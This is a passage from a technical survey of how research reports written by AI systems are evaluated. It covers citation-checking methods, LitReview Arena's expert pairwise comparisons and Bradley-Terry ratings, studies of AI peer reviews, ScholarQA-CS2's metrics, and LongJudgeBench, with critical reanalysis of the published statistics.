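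This clearly shows that a citation can support a wrong claim, but it is weaker evidence that DREAM would catch such claims in practice. The false claims include that the Earth is flat and that the Moon landings were staged, which many web pages refute, and the evaluators were given the claims directly rather than having to find them in a report. A wrong death toll for one city might have no published correction, and DREAM would then probably label it unverifiable and leave it out of the score. Ben Avraham and colleagues did not compare DREAM's factuality verdicts with experts' verdicts on claims from real reports.

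Giving a judge outside information can also create errors. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested whether judges could detect when a newer document had replaced a cited one. Judges given the publisher's complete record of replacements did almost as well as a simple lookup. When the record was missing entries, they caught markedly fewer outdated citations than they had from the texts alone. An agent whose search misses the revised death toll may likewise become more confident in the old one. If the agent and the research system use the same search engine, they are likely to miss the same pages.

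Factuality and citation quality also diverge in ordinary reports. On DeepResearch Bench's English questions, the open-source agent Tongyi Deep Research cited no sources, so it scored zero for citation integrity, which combines how often claims have citations with how often those citations support them. Its factuality score, 58.6%, was still the highest of the three systems tested. LangChain's agent had the best citation integrity (14.4%) and the lowest factuality (46.0%).

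### Coverage of the four properties

| Method | The citation exists | It supports the claim | The source is right | Nothing important is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACT | Only in that the page must load | Yes, for cited statements | No | No |
| DEER | Share of sources that load | Yes, including for claims traced to earlier citations | Only through a rating of the source's reliability | Against the experts' guidance |
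| DREAM | Only in that the page must load | Yes, for cited claims | Up to 30 claims, checked by independent search | Against the agent's list of facts |
| Verifier tested by Leung and colleagues | Whether the link works | Yes | No | No |

Omissions are the hardest of the four to measure, because no sentence in the report shows what is missing. FACT's count of effective citations rises with the amount of supported material, however trivial, and doesn't measure omissions. DEER and DREAM both need a list of what the report should contain, and that list can leave things out, as any rubric can. DREAM's list is cheaper and more current than an expert's, but it depends on what a search finds. Human raters gave the agent's questions an average of 0.92 out of 1 for relevance, clarity and verifiability. Those ratings don't cover completeness, so a list could score just as well without a question about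 the two districts where most of the residents died.

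## LitReview Arena and experts choosing between two reviews

An expert who reads two reports on the same question may notice an omission that no prepared list covers. For example, if only one of two heat-wave reports explains that most of the deaths occurred in two districts, the expert can easily see what the other left out.

Choosing is also easier than scoring. To give a report 7 out of 10, an expert needs a stable idea of what a 7 looks like and has to apply it the same way to every report. Suppose one expert gives two heat-wave reports 8 and 7, while a stricter one gives them 5 and 4. Their scores are three points apart, but they prefer the same report. However, a choice doesn't show how much better the preferred report is, or whether it is any good.

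### Five questions about two drafts

In *LitReview Arena*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked experts to choose between literature reviews, which summarise the research on a topic. The study, from the machine learning conference ICML, compares drafts by nine AI systems with one another and with drafts by people.

The topics come from a pool of more than 3,000 survey papers on artificial intelligence, published from 2022 to 2025 and each cited more than 50 times. A language model reduced each survey to a short topic, and the systems had to write a literature review on it. The 105 experts all had experience writing AI papers. They filled in a questionnaire about their research areas and the papers they knew best, and Zhao and colleagues used the answers to match experts to topics.

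Each expert saw two drafts side by side, in random order and without the systems' names, and could follow citations or search for other papers. The expert then answered five questions:

- Which draft cites a more complete set of relevant papers?
- Which one supports its claims better with citations?
- Which one organises earlier work more clearly?
- Which one identifies more important and less obvious gaps in the research?
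- Which one would the expert prefer as a starting point for a literature review? (This is "overall utility".)

Experts could answer with the first draft, the second draft, "tie" (the drafts are comparably good) or "both bad" (neither is acceptable). Without "both bad", two useless drafts would look the same in the data as two equally good ones. The study collected about 3,000 judgments, each with five answers.

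### From choices to ratings

A system's share of wins depends on its opponents, so a mediocre system could look strong if it was mostly compared with weak ones. The Bradley-Terry model corrects for this by estimating a strength score for each system from all the comparisons together.

It assumes that odds multiply. If experts prefer North's reports to South's at odds of 2 to 1, and South's to East's at 3 to 1, then they should prefer North's to East's at 6 to 1. Each system's strength *s* can therefore be its odds against some fixed system. The odds of *A* against *B* are *s*ₐ/*s*ᵦ, which makes the probability that an expert prefers *A*

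*P* = *s*ₐ / (*s*ₐ + *s*ᵦ).

Strengths can differ by factors of thousands, so leaderboards usually show their logarithms. With *R* = 400 log₁₀ *s*, plus any constant, the formula becomes

*P* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*ᵦ − *R*ₐ)/400)).

A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Only differences between ratings matter, so the constant has no effect.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Ideation Arena*, a similar study of research proposals, write out how to fit the model. Let *y* be 1 if *A* wins a comparison, 0 if *B* wins and 0.5 for a draw. The best ratings are those that maximise the sum, over all comparisons, of

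*y* ln *P* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *P*).

Setting the slope of this sum to zero for each system means that the number of wins the model predicts for that system must equal its actual number of wins, with a draw counting as half a win.

Elo ratings, which come from chess, use the same curve but change after every match. The winner gains *K*(1 − *P*) points, where *P* was its predicted chance of winning, and the loser drops by the same amount. The final ratings therefore depend on the order of the matches, unlike those from a Bradley-Terry fit. Zhao and colleagues fitted a Bradley-Terry model and presented the results as Elo-style ratings.

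On overall utility, human drafts have a rating of 1668.8 and GPT-5.2 has 1449.1. The difference is 219.7 points, so on the 400-point scale GPT-5.2 should win

1 / (1 + 10^(219.7/400)) = 1 / (1 + 3.54) = 0.22,

or 22% of its comparisons with human drafts. The table gives the same calculation for the other systems, together with ratings from a model judge, which a later part of this section discusses.

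| Drafts by | Experts' rating | Implied wins against human drafts (%) | Model judge's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1668.8 | | 310 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1449.1 | 22.0 | 2490 |
| Sonar Deep Research | 1285.9 | 9.9 | 2096 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1135.5 | 4.4 | 1068 |
| Qwen Deep Research | 1117.3 | 4.0 | 1370 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 874.1 | 1.0 | 761 |
| Qwen3 235B | 836.2 | 0.8 | 923 |
| Grok 4 | 799.2 | 0.7 | 521 |
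| GLM 4.6 | 434.3 | 0.1 | 251 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 400.2 | 0.1 | 165 |

GPT-5.2's ratings imply that it would win 46% of comparisons against people on the question of claim support, but only 19% on research gaps.

### The 23% preference rate

The AI systems won 208 of their 904 decisive matches against human drafts on overall utility, a preference rate of 23.0%. The abstract gives this as the rate for "the strongest current systems", but the count combines results from the AI systems.

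"Decisive" means the rate leaves out ties and pairs in which both drafts were bad. Zhao and colleagues do not say how many of these there were. If there had been 300, counting each as half a win would raise the rate to 29.7%, and counting each as a failure to win would lower it to 17.3%. Dropping ties also hides how often experts saw no difference. A system that won 23 comparisons and lost 77 would have the same rate whether it tied none or 900.

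A "both bad" answer is awkward to score under any of these rules. Chen and colleagues count it as a draw in their main ratings, so each system gets half a win for a proposal the expert considered unacceptable. They also tested a version of the ratings that models this answer separately.

The pooled rate also depends on how often each system was matched against human drafts. Suppose GPT-5.2 wins 22% of such matches and OpenAI Deep Research wins 1%. If each system has half the matches, the pooled rate is 11.5%. If GPT-5.2 has eight out of every nine, the pooled rate is 19.7%, although neither system has improved. The paper doesn't break down the 904 matches by system.

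This breakdown would also help to settle which scale the ratings use, since Zhao and colleagues never state the divisor. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) calls a divisor of 400 and a *K* of 32 conventional, and Zhao and colleagues do report a *K* of 32. *OmniScientist* (2025), which introduces ScienceArena, the wider platform that includes LitReview Arena, also uses a divisor of 400.

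But the match record doesn't fit that scale. A Bradley-Terry fit has to reproduce the human drafts' total number of wins. On the 400-point scale, no AI system has more than a 22% chance of beating them, so no mixture of systems could reach the recorded 23%, and counting ties as half-wins would widen the gap. If all nine systems had been compared with the human drafts equally often, the ratings would imply a pooled AI win rate of only about 5%.

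One possible explanation is that the ratings are 400 times the natural logarithm of the strengths, not the base-10 logarithm. GPT-5.2 would then win about 37% of its matches with human drafts, and equal matching would give a pooled rate of about 16%. The order of the systems is the same on either scale, but the 22% figure holds only if the scale is base-10 with a divisor of 400.

Zhao and colleagues also do not explain who wrote the human drafts or under what conditions, though they describe them as expert-written and treat them as an upper bound. The drafts may be the published surveys that supplied the topics. If so, they had an advantage, because each topic was a summary of the human text, and an expert might recognise a well-known survey even without its authors' names. But a system with web search could also have found the survey and borrowed from it.

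### What the experts agreed on

Experts who judged the same pair agreed 86% of the time on overall utility and 83% on coverage, but only 64% on structure and 56% each on claim support and research gaps. These figures probably come from very few comparisons, because all five match whole multiples of 1/36 to three decimal places, which would be unlikely in a large sample. With 36 comparisons, the standard error would be about 6 percentage points for overall utility and 8 for research gaps.

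Chen and colleagues had far more overlapping judgments, covering 3,888 pairs of research proposals. Their experts agreed on overall quality only 56.8% of the time, counting ties as half-votes, so asking experts to compare doesn't guarantee agreement, even though comparing may be easier than scoring.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that usefulness depends more on structure and research gaps than on the number of citations. Across the ten sources of drafts, the ranking on overall utility correlated at 0.99 with the ranking on structure, 0.96 with research gaps and 0.90 with coverage. But the same experts answered all five questions about each pair, so a good general impression of one draft could influence every answer. In both comparisons that the paper describes in detail, the draft that won on structure lost overall.

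Appearances can influence experts too. *OmniScientist* found that voters on ScienceArena's literature reviews consistently preferred answers with more citations, even when the text discussed each source only briefly. The instructions for LitReview Arena warn experts not to treat more citations as better coverage. Evaluators can also adjust preference rates for length, but that wouldn't remove a preference for long bibliographies. An earlier version of *LitReview Arena* acknowledges that pairwise preferences do not fully separate style from substance.

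### A model judge that ranked people eighth

To test whether a model could replace the experts, Zhao and colleagues gave 500 of the pairs to Qwen3 235B with a short prompt containing the five questions. They then fitted ratings to its choices and compared the two rankings using Spearman's ρ, a correlation between ranks. If *d* is the difference between a system's two ranks and there are *n* systems, then without ties

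ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

On overall utility, the rank correlation between the judge and the experts was ρ = 0.467. The experts ranked the human drafts first, but the judge ranked GPT-5.2 first and the human drafts eighth out of ten. The experts' ratings imply that six of the systems the judge placed above the human drafts would almost never beat them.

In the table's measure of agreement with experts, the judge gets half credit whenever the experts answered "tie" or "both bad". The fourth column is calculated from the published ratings.

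| Question | Judge's agreement with experts | Published ρ | ρ without human drafts | Agreement between experts | Agreement between two judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.586 | 0.552 | 0.78 | 0.833 | 0.783 |
| Claim support | 0.554 | 0.442 | 0.87 | 0.556 | 0.747 |
| Structure | 0.598 | 0.467 | 0.98 | 0.639 | 0.747 |
| Research gaps | 0.620 | 0.430 | 0.97 | 0.556 | 0.739 |
| Overall utility | 0.606 | 0.467 | 0.97 | 0.861 | 0.747 |

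Zhao and colleagues conclude from the published correlations that the judge assesses coverage moderately well but fails on questions that require synthesis, especially structure and research gaps. The other figures suggest a different explanation. The judge's agreement with experts on individual pairs was highest for research gaps. When the human drafts are left out, its ranking of the nine AI systems nearly matches the experts' on structure and research gaps and differs most on coverage. The low correlations seem to come mostly from one large error, in that the judge rates the human drafts too low.

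In the published ratings for overall utility, Σ*d*² is 60 with all ten sources included, and that error, which drops the human drafts from first to eighth, accounts for 49 of it. These ratings give a ρ of 0.64, not 0.467. The paper doesn't explain the difference, though it could arise if the experts' ranking was recalculated on the 500 pairs.

A high correlation among the AI systems doesn't make the judge reliable on individual drafts. Its agreement with experts was only about 60%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Because neutral answers get half credit, even a perfect judge would score below 100%.

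A second judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, agreed with Qwen on about 75% of pairs, more often than Qwen agreed with the experts. The two judges come from different developers, yet they shared a preference that the experts did not. Zhao and colleagues suspect that both models reward a fluent, polished style.

### LitJudge and its expert examples

LitJudge is the same judge with expert material added to the prompt, so it needs no further training. For each new pair, the prompt includes up to three earlier pairs whose drafts have a similar structure and three on similar topics, all with the experts' verdicts. It also includes three research gaps taken from human drafts, chosen to be relevant but not repetitive.

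With these additions, ρ on overall utility rose from 0.467 to 0.792, although the abstract gives the final figure as about 0.78. ρ rose the most for research gaps, from 0.430 to 0.842, and hardly changed for coverage (0.552 to 0.576). A control with three random examples of each kind reached 0.634 on overall utility, so about half of the gain came from having any examples and the other half from choosing them well.

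The improvement also depends on the model:

| Judge model | ρ on overall utility, short prompt | ρ on overall utility, LitJudge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 0.467 | 0.792 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.636 | 0.673 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.770 | 0.952 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.809 | 0.976 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the short prompt did slightly better than Qwen did with all the expert examples. Much of the original failure may therefore be specific to the weaker judges.

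LitJudge's gains might come largely from learning that experts prefer human drafts. It could have learned this from its examples, which include expert verdicts, and from the research gaps, which are samples of human writing. Moving the human drafts from eighth to first in Qwen's ranking, with no other change, would raise its ρ on the published ratings from 0.64 to 0.98. Reporting LitJudge's correlation without the human drafts would show whether it also became better at comparing AI systems.

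The evidence that LitJudge works on new material is limited. Zhao and colleagues used the same 500 pairs for calibration and evaluation, and they do not say whether an example could share a topic or draft with the pair under test. A figure caption mentions a test on held-out subfields, which make up 20% of the total, but the paper does not mention held-out systems. In a pilot study on biology, LitJudge raised ρ on overall utility from 0.59 to 0.88, so the method may carry over to another field, but the systems there also appear in the main study. A developer with a new system needs to know whether LitJudge can evaluate it without having seen examples of its output.

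The abstract compares LitJudge's ρ of 0.78 to the consistency between experts, but the two figures are not comparable. The experts' figure, 0.861, is their agreement on individual pairs, which the paper doesn't report for LitJudge.

### AI peer reviews that editors preferred

The systems in LitReview Arena date from 2025, and a newer study of another kind of expert writing reached the opposite result. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, October 2026), a Harvard working paper, compared AI reviews of paper manuscripts with peer reviews by human researchers.

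*AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) used 134 human reviews of 124 manuscripts from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays experts well to comment on manuscripts before they are submitted to a journal. The manuscripts' authors seem to have valued the reviews, since 88% of the 74 who answered a survey rated the quality of theirs as high or very high.

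Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same manuscripts in two ways: with the human reviewers' instructions and no tools, and with web search and a prompt written for the purpose. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then compared the AI and human reviews in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it both times. Three former journal editors also judged ten randomly chosen pairs without knowing who had written each review.

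King and Worthington report that the AI review ranked higher in 87% to 100% of pairs, overall and in each area, such as methods or use of sources. According to Dolan, the former editors also preferred the AI reviews in the large majority of cases, and the AI reviews contained incorrect claims about a third as often as the human reviews.

For the overall ranking, GPT-5.5 was given only the two reviews, so it couldn't check whether a criticism was true of the manuscript. In a later test that included the manuscript, it preferred the AI review in at least 132 of 134 pairs and never preferred the human one in both presentation orders. The treatment of ties makes almost no difference here, because with 132 wins and two ties the preference rate is 100% if ties are dropped and 99.3% if they count as half-wins.

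Using a judge from a different developer guards against GPT-5.5 favouring its own family's text, but it does not rule out a general preference for AI writing, like the one that Qwen and DeepSeek shared. The editors' verdicts are the best evidence against that explanation, but they cover only ten pairs. Even if the AI review had won all ten, a 95% confidence interval for its true win rate would extend down to 69%.

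Other comparisons have had mixed results. King and Worthington mention a study of 119 articles at the medical journal *BMJ Open*, in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. They also mention a cardiology journal where two editors rated reviews of 40 manuscripts blind and gave the AI-written ones higher marks on five of seven criteria.

The two arenas also involve different tasks. A peer reviewer comments on one manuscript in a couple of pages, while someone writing a literature review has to organise a whole field, so Claude could be better than people at peer review and GPT-5.2 worse than people at literature reviews. Differences between the models and between the human writers could also explain the contrast. Comparing current systems with human literature reviews of known origin would help separate these explanations.

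Critics of the Harvard study dispute how far its result extends. Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, calls its methodology flawed. Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, accepts the study as a limited demonstration that AI reviews can help improve papers, but thinks publication decisions still need an accountable editor and trusted human reviewers. EconoTimes (2026), in *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons*, points out that the experiment did not test such decisions. A preference between two reviews also does not establish which would lead to the better paper. Researchers could test this by having authors revise their manuscripts using one review or the other, and then asking experts to compare the revised versions.

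## ScholarQA-CS2 and automatic scores tested against expert preferences

When an expert prefers one report to another, the choice doesn't show which qualities decided it. ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark from the Allen Institute for AI, measures four qualities separately and averages them into one score. In March 2026, Hwang and colleagues at the institute published a test of how well this score predicts experts' preferences. They also had experts rate the four qualities directly. These ratings help distinguish a metric that measures its quality badly from one that measures its quality well when that quality has little influence on which report experts prefer.

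The benchmark's 100 test questions are about computer science and come from users of a tool that answers questions from scientific papers. Another 100 questions are for development.

### Four metrics and their average

Gemini 2.5 Flash judges every report on answer recall, answer relevance, citation precision and citation recall. Answer recall is the share of the necessary points that the report covers, and answer relevance is the share of its paragraphs that directly address the question. A citation counts towards precision even if it only partly supports the claim. The overall score is the plain average of the four metrics, so the two citation metrics account for half of it.

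Answer recall needs a list of necessary points. In *AstaBench* (2025), which introduced the benchmark, a model extracts candidate points from ten systems' reports on the same question, merges similar ones and marks each as critical or valuable. The judge then scores the report 0, 1 or 2 on each point, and critical points count double. Suppose a report fully covers one critical point, half covers another, fully covers one valuable point and misses a second. Its answer recall is (2 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 + 1 + 0) / 6, or 67%.

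This method favours systems whose reports were used to make the lists. When the institute rebuilt the lists, leaving out one system's reports at a time, three of the five systems tested lost an average of 2.5 points of answer recall, and the other two lost less than one point. A loss of 2.5 points lowers the overall score by only about 0.6, but a new system would be at that disadvantage.

Experts preferred the pooled lists. Hwang and colleagues asked them to rank three lists by coverage and usefulness for each of 25 questions. The pooled list won 70% of its comparisons, a list that a model wrote using DeepResearch Bench's method won 40%, and a list that people had written for an earlier dataset won 28%. Ranking by coverage probably helped the pooled list, because it was drawn from ten reports.

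For the citation metrics, most systems supply quotations from the papers they cite. The judge can give half credit if it has only a paper's title. The judge doesn't check that the paper exists or contains the quotation, so these metrics measure only whether the supplied text supports the claim.

### Random, near-expert and deep-expert questions

Hwang and colleagues recruited five experts, four with doctorates and one with a master's degree, through the freelance marketplace Upwork. The experts read three reports on a question and awarded gold, silver and bronze medals, with ties allowed. Each set of medals gives three pairwise comparisons.

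| Setting | Questions | Pairs of reports | What the experts did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 200 from the benchmark, assigned at random | 600 | Ranked the reports |
| Near-expert | 20 that four experts chose as within or near their own field | 60 | Rated the four qualities, then ranked the reports |
| Deep-expert | 25 that the five experts wrote about topics they knew intimately | 75 | Rated the four qualities, then ranked the reports |

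To rate the qualities, experts flagged irrelevant passages, scored coverage on a five-point scale, and checked the citations for five to eight claims they considered central. This took about 90 minutes for three reports, twice as long as ranking alone.

The judge's scores are rarely identical, so Hwang and colleagues counted close scores as ties. They chose the threshold that made the judge tie about as often as the experts did.

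### Agreement on individual pairs

Two experts judged every pair in the random setting and gave the same verdict on 55.0%. The overall score agreed with the experts on 51.6%. A tie counts as a third verdict, so these figures are not comparable with the 71% from RACE's human study, which compared averaged scores.

In many of the experts' disagreements, only one expert declared a tie. Hwang and colleagues report that giving half credit for these cases raises agreement to 82.9%, but even if every disagreement were of this kind, half credit would raise it to at most 77.5% (55.0% plus half of the remaining 45.0%). Full credit could produce 82.9%, which would mean that the experts chose opposite winners on about 17% of pairs.

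The judge can match both experts when they agree, but at most one when they differ. If each expert's verdict counts separately, no judge could therefore exceed 77.5% agreement on these pairs.

The judge isn't equivalent to another expert, even though its 51.6% agreement is close to the experts' 55.0%. On pairs where both experts gave the same verdict, agreement could have reached 100%, but the overall score matched them only 62.4% of the time. Changing the judge model made little difference, with agreement on all pairs ranging from 51.5% to 57.1% across six configurations of Gemini, Claude and GPT models.

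Evaluators still often treat agreement between people as the level a judge has to reach. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 research ideas, and their scores correlated with one another at 0.57 on average. GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated with theirs at 0.59, which the paper cites as support for using it as a judge. But if each expert's score is a shared opinion plus independent error, a judge that captured the shared opinion perfectly would correlate with a single expert at √0.57, or about 0.75. By that standard, GPT-6 Astra has room to improve, and matching the experts' level of agreement is little evidence of whether its errors resemble theirs.

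### A correlation based on 15 pairs of systems

The overall score agreed somewhat better with the experts when it was averaged over many questions to rank whole systems. Kendall's tau was 0.40 for systems, compared with 0.25 for individual reports. The six systems included the institute's own Asta Scholar QA and a small model trained on its answers.

| System | Experts' rank | Overall score's rank |
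|---|---|---|
| Asta Scholar QA | 1 | 1 |
| Small model trained on its answers | 2 | 3 |
| OpenAI deep research | 3 | 5 |
| STORM | 4 | 4 |
| Elicit | 5 | 2 |
| Perplexity | 6 | 6 |

Six systems make only 15 pairs. The two rankings in the table agree on the order of 11 pairs and disagree on four, so tau is (11 − 4) / 15, or 0.47. *AstaBench* gives this value for the test questions alone. Two rankings of six systems without ties can't give a tau of exactly 0.40, because they would have to agree on 10.5 pairs. The published 0.40 may be an average of separate results for the test and development questions.

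With so few pairs, one reversal changes tau a lot. When Hwang and colleagues kept only the verdicts both experts agreed on, tau rose to 0.60, which can mean that 12 pairs were in the same order and three were not. One more reversal would bring tau back to 0.47, and one fewer would raise it to 0.73. A random ranking of six systems would reach 0.60 or higher about 7% of the time.

Without Elicit, a research assistant for scientific literature, tau rises to 0.70 on all the data and to 1.00 on the verdicts where the experts agreed. Elicit is also in three of the four reversed pairs in the table. But Hwang and colleagues excluded it after seeing that it caused the disagreement, and removing the worst-fitting system usually raises a correlation. A random ranking of five systems chosen in advance has a 1 in 120 chance of matching the experts' ranking perfectly. The chance rises to about 1 in 28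 if an evaluator can start with six systems and drop the one that fits worst.

Elicit may be a special case. Hwang and colleagues converted all the reports to a common format, which may have spoiled Elicit's presentation, and experts often found its claims confusing. Still, the judge ranked Elicit's reports second even though people found them hard to follow. A developer testing a new system can't know whether the judge will overrate it too.

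Hwang and colleagues conclude that preference rankings are suitable for testing how well a score ranks systems, but not for testing it on single reports or single metrics.

### Single metrics and ratings of the same quality

In the random setting, the average of the four metrics predicted expert preferences better than any single metric did. Agreement was 47.3% for answer recall, about 42% for both citation metrics, and 34.5% for answer relevance. Experts may care about several qualities at once, in which case no single metric should be expected to predict their choices.

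The test is fairer in the near-expert and deep-expert settings, because the experts also rated each quality. The table shows how often the judge's metric agreed with an expert's overall preference and with the expert's rating of the same quality. In the bottom row, the rating is the average of the expert's four ratings.

| Judge's metric | Near-expert: preference (%) | Near-expert: same quality (%) | Deep-expert: preference (%) | Deep-expert: same quality (%) |
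|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer recall | 25.0 | 58.3 | 25.3 | 60.0 |
| Answer relevance | 31.7 | 43.3 | 22.7 | 54.7 |
| Citation precision | 53.3 | 50.0 | 49.3 | 50.7 |
| Citation recall | 43.3 | 63.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Overall score | 65.0 | 66.7 | 57.3 | 58.7 |

Answer recall's agreement with experts changes most between the two comparisons. It agrees reasonably well with their ratings of coverage, but someone who had only their preferences might have discarded it as worthless. Only citation precision has almost the same agreement in both comparisons.

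One likely reason is that the experts and the judge checked different claims. The experts selected their own, while the judge worked through each section of the report. In a follow-up, 15 researchers assessed 80 claims that the judge had also assessed. They agreed with it 69% of the time on whether a claim had full support and 75% on whether a citation supported its claim. In 85% of the disagreements, the judge was more lenient. Most of the judges in PwC's test of citation verifiers erred the other way, rejecting too many good citations, so evaluators can't apply the same correction to every judge.

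An automatic evaluator may not agree closely with people even when both rate the same quality. In CompareDR, Wu and colleagues had people compare 80 pairs of reports overall and on five dimensions. The automatic evaluator matched their judgments on 78.75% of pairs for reasoning but only 58.75% for evidence, even though it could look up important claims.

### Deeper expertise and lower agreement

The overall score matched near-experts' preferences on 65.0% of pairs and deep experts' preferences on 57.3%. Tau was also higher for near-experts in nine of the ten comparisons in the table. Hwang and colleagues conclude that the judge can stand in for a researcher who knows the general area, but not for one who knows the exact topic.

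The samples are too small to settle this. The two preference figures correspond to 39 of 60 pairs and 43 of 75, and the difference between them is smaller than its standard error of about eight points, even if the pairs are treated as independent. The questions and one of the systems also differed. Hwang and colleagues couldn't get access to Elicit for the deep-expert setting, so they used FutureHouse's Falcon instead. That substitution makes the drop a little more convincing, because leaving out Elicit had raised agreement elsewhere.

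For relevance, by contrast, agreement on the experts' own ratings was higher for deep experts (54.7%) than for near-experts (43.3%). To find out why, Hwang and colleagues returned to 151 passages that an expert and the judge had classified differently. The experts could keep their own answer, switch to the judge's, or call the difference subjective. Both groups kept their own answer only 15% to 17% of the time. Near-experts switched to the judge's answer more often than deep experts, who were more likely to call the difference subjective.

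The experts saw the judge's reasoning where it was available, which may have persuaded some of them. Even so, they considered at least 83% of their original labels mistaken or debatable. Treating those labels as the truth would have meant counting every one of these disagreements as an error by the judge.

The choice of experts should therefore depend on who will use the reports. Agreement with well-informed generalists may be the relevant test for a city council member reading about heat waves, but it probably isn't for an epidemiologist checking how the report estimates deaths.

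### Experts who value different things

The five experts also seem to have valued different things in a report. Hwang and colleagues compared each expert's rankings with that expert's own ratings. One expert's preferences followed relevance and coverage most closely, while another's followed citation recall and relevance. Background, organisation and flow, which the benchmark doesn't measure, also mattered more to some experts than to others. Each expert rated the reports on at most ten questions, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

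Where experts' preferences really differ, the differences limit what any single score can achieve. Suppose one heat-wave report covers more measures and another has better evidence for fewer of them. Two experts could agree about these strengths and still prefer different reports. Averaging their verdicts would produce a tie, which neither expert chose. Clearer instructions about what to value might reduce the disagreement, but the results would then reflect the instructions as well as the experts' preferences.

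An evaluator could instead publish the four metrics separately and let readers apply their own weights. That works only if each metric is accurate on its own, and the table above suggests that the judge is still far from reliable on any of them.

### Agreement depends on which systems are compared

Hwang and colleagues recalculated agreement in the random setting for different groups of systems.

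| Systems compared | Experts with each other (%) | Overall score with experts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The two best | 55.3 | 43.4 |
| The three best | 57.0 | 44.6 |
| All six | 55.0 | 51.6 |
| All except Elicit | 57.0 | 58.9 |
| One good, one middling, one poor | 64.1 | 71.4 |
| One good, one poor | 73.1 | 83.7 |

The same judge, with the same prompts, agrees with experts 43% of the time in one row and 84% in another. When one system is good and the other is poor, it agrees with the experts more often than they agree with each other.

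This makes it hard to compare judges across benchmarks. In LitReview Arena, where the systems varied widely in quality, Zhao and colleagues found 86% agreement between experts on overall utility. Wu and colleagues sampled pairs with small, medium and large gaps between the machine's scores. Their evaluator matched 69 of 80 human preferences, or 86%, with a 95% interval from 77.5% to 93.75%. People declared only seven ties, and the evaluator missed all of them, so it was right on 69 of the 73 pairs with a winner. GPT-5.5, simply given both reports and asked for a verdict, matched 67 of the 80. Newer models, fewer ties and clearer winners probably each explain part of the difference from ScholarQA-CS2.

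Developers usually compare two good versions of the same system, which is the hardest case in the table. The two best systems in the study were similar in this way because one was a small model trained on the other's answers. The overall score's 43.4% agreement on those pairs is more relevant to a developer than the figure for all six systems.

### What ten pairs can establish

A newer study, *The Alien Space of Science* (Artiles, Weiss and colleagues, 2026), used human agreement to justify a judge of research reports. It introduced a way to find research ideas that fit existing knowledge but that current researchers are unlikely to propose. An automated pipeline ran experiments on 40 ideas from four sources and completed reports on 38 of them. GPT-5.5 then compared the reports in pairs.

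To check this judge, Artiles and colleagues recruited 50 people with graduate degrees and expertise in computer science or AI. Each person compared one of ten pairs of reports without knowing where the ideas came from, and five people rated each pair. Two people who rated the same pair agreed 58% of the time, while the judge agreed with individual people 68% of the time. The judge matched the majority on eight of the ten pairs. Artiles and colleagues conclude that it follows the experts' consensus more closely than a typical individual does.

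Matching the majority on eight out of ten pairs is weak evidence, because a judge that tossed a coin would do at least that well 5.5% of the time, and an exact 95% interval for the true rate runs from 44% to 97%. Artiles and colleagues compare the 68% figure with 58%, which falls within the interval they give for the 68%, from 54% to 80%.

If everyone had to choose one of the two reports, only two patterns of votes fit all three published figures, with either three or seven of the ten pairs split three to two. One person changing sides would have reversed the majority on any of those pairs.

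The experts may not have agreed more often than they would have by chance. If all 50 people had tossed coins, their average agreement would have been at least 58% in about 9% of such studies. The reports may have been close in quality, or the experts may have valued different things. Either way, the experts had little consensus on these pairs, so the study can't show much about how well a judge would follow a consensus. Artiles and colleagues acknowledge that their human study is small.

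Human evaluations of generated text often don't justify their sample size. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) examined 284 computational linguistics papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people evaluated long generated texts. None used a power analysis, which estimates how many judgments a study needs to detect a difference of a given size. Only 9% reported statistical metrics, and about half of the papers with more than one annotator reported a figure for agreement between annotators.

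The report comparison would need to be much larger to reliably distinguish a true agreement rate of 68% from one of 58%. A study would need about 360 independent judgments for each rate to have an 80% chance of doing so, according to a rough power analysis. Asking more people about the same ten pairs would make the majority preferences more reliable, but it would still test the judge on only ten pairs. Adding new pairs would do more to show how the judge performs on other reports.

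## LongJudgeBench and how far rubrics and references help a judge

LongJudgeBench, which Chen and colleagues at Tsinghua University released in June 2026, is large enough to show which kinds of help, such as rubrics and references, make a judge more accurate. A test on ten pairs of reports is too small for that. The benchmark has 1,944 items for judges to assess, and its texts average 9,250 tokens, compared with averages of 94 to 446 tokens in the seven earlier judge benchmarks that Chen and colleagues measured.

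### Six datasets and eight judges

| Dataset | Items | Average length (tokens) | What people judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench | 200 | 18,013 | Quality of Chinese research reports |
| RealDeepResearch | 640 | 10,131 | Structure, presentation and bias of Chinese and English reports |
| SurGE | 82 | 28,758 | Structure and content of four surveys on the same computer science topic |
| WritingPreferenceBench | 526 | 3,509 | Which of two pieces of creative writing is better |
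| VerifyBench | 316 | 3,053 | Whether a model's final answer is correct |
| MA | 180 | 4,764 | Which of two medical reviews has more insight |

Five of the datasets already existed. Chen and colleagues built RealDeepResearch themselves by giving four commercial products 40 tasks, each with four versions of the prompt. One version included superficial appeals to authority and hidden logical flaws. At least two people scored each of the 640 documents, which cost about $2,260 in total, or at most $1.77 per reading. At the medical annotators' rate of 100 yuan an hour, that pays for about eight minutes, so the annotators may have read the documents fairly quickly.

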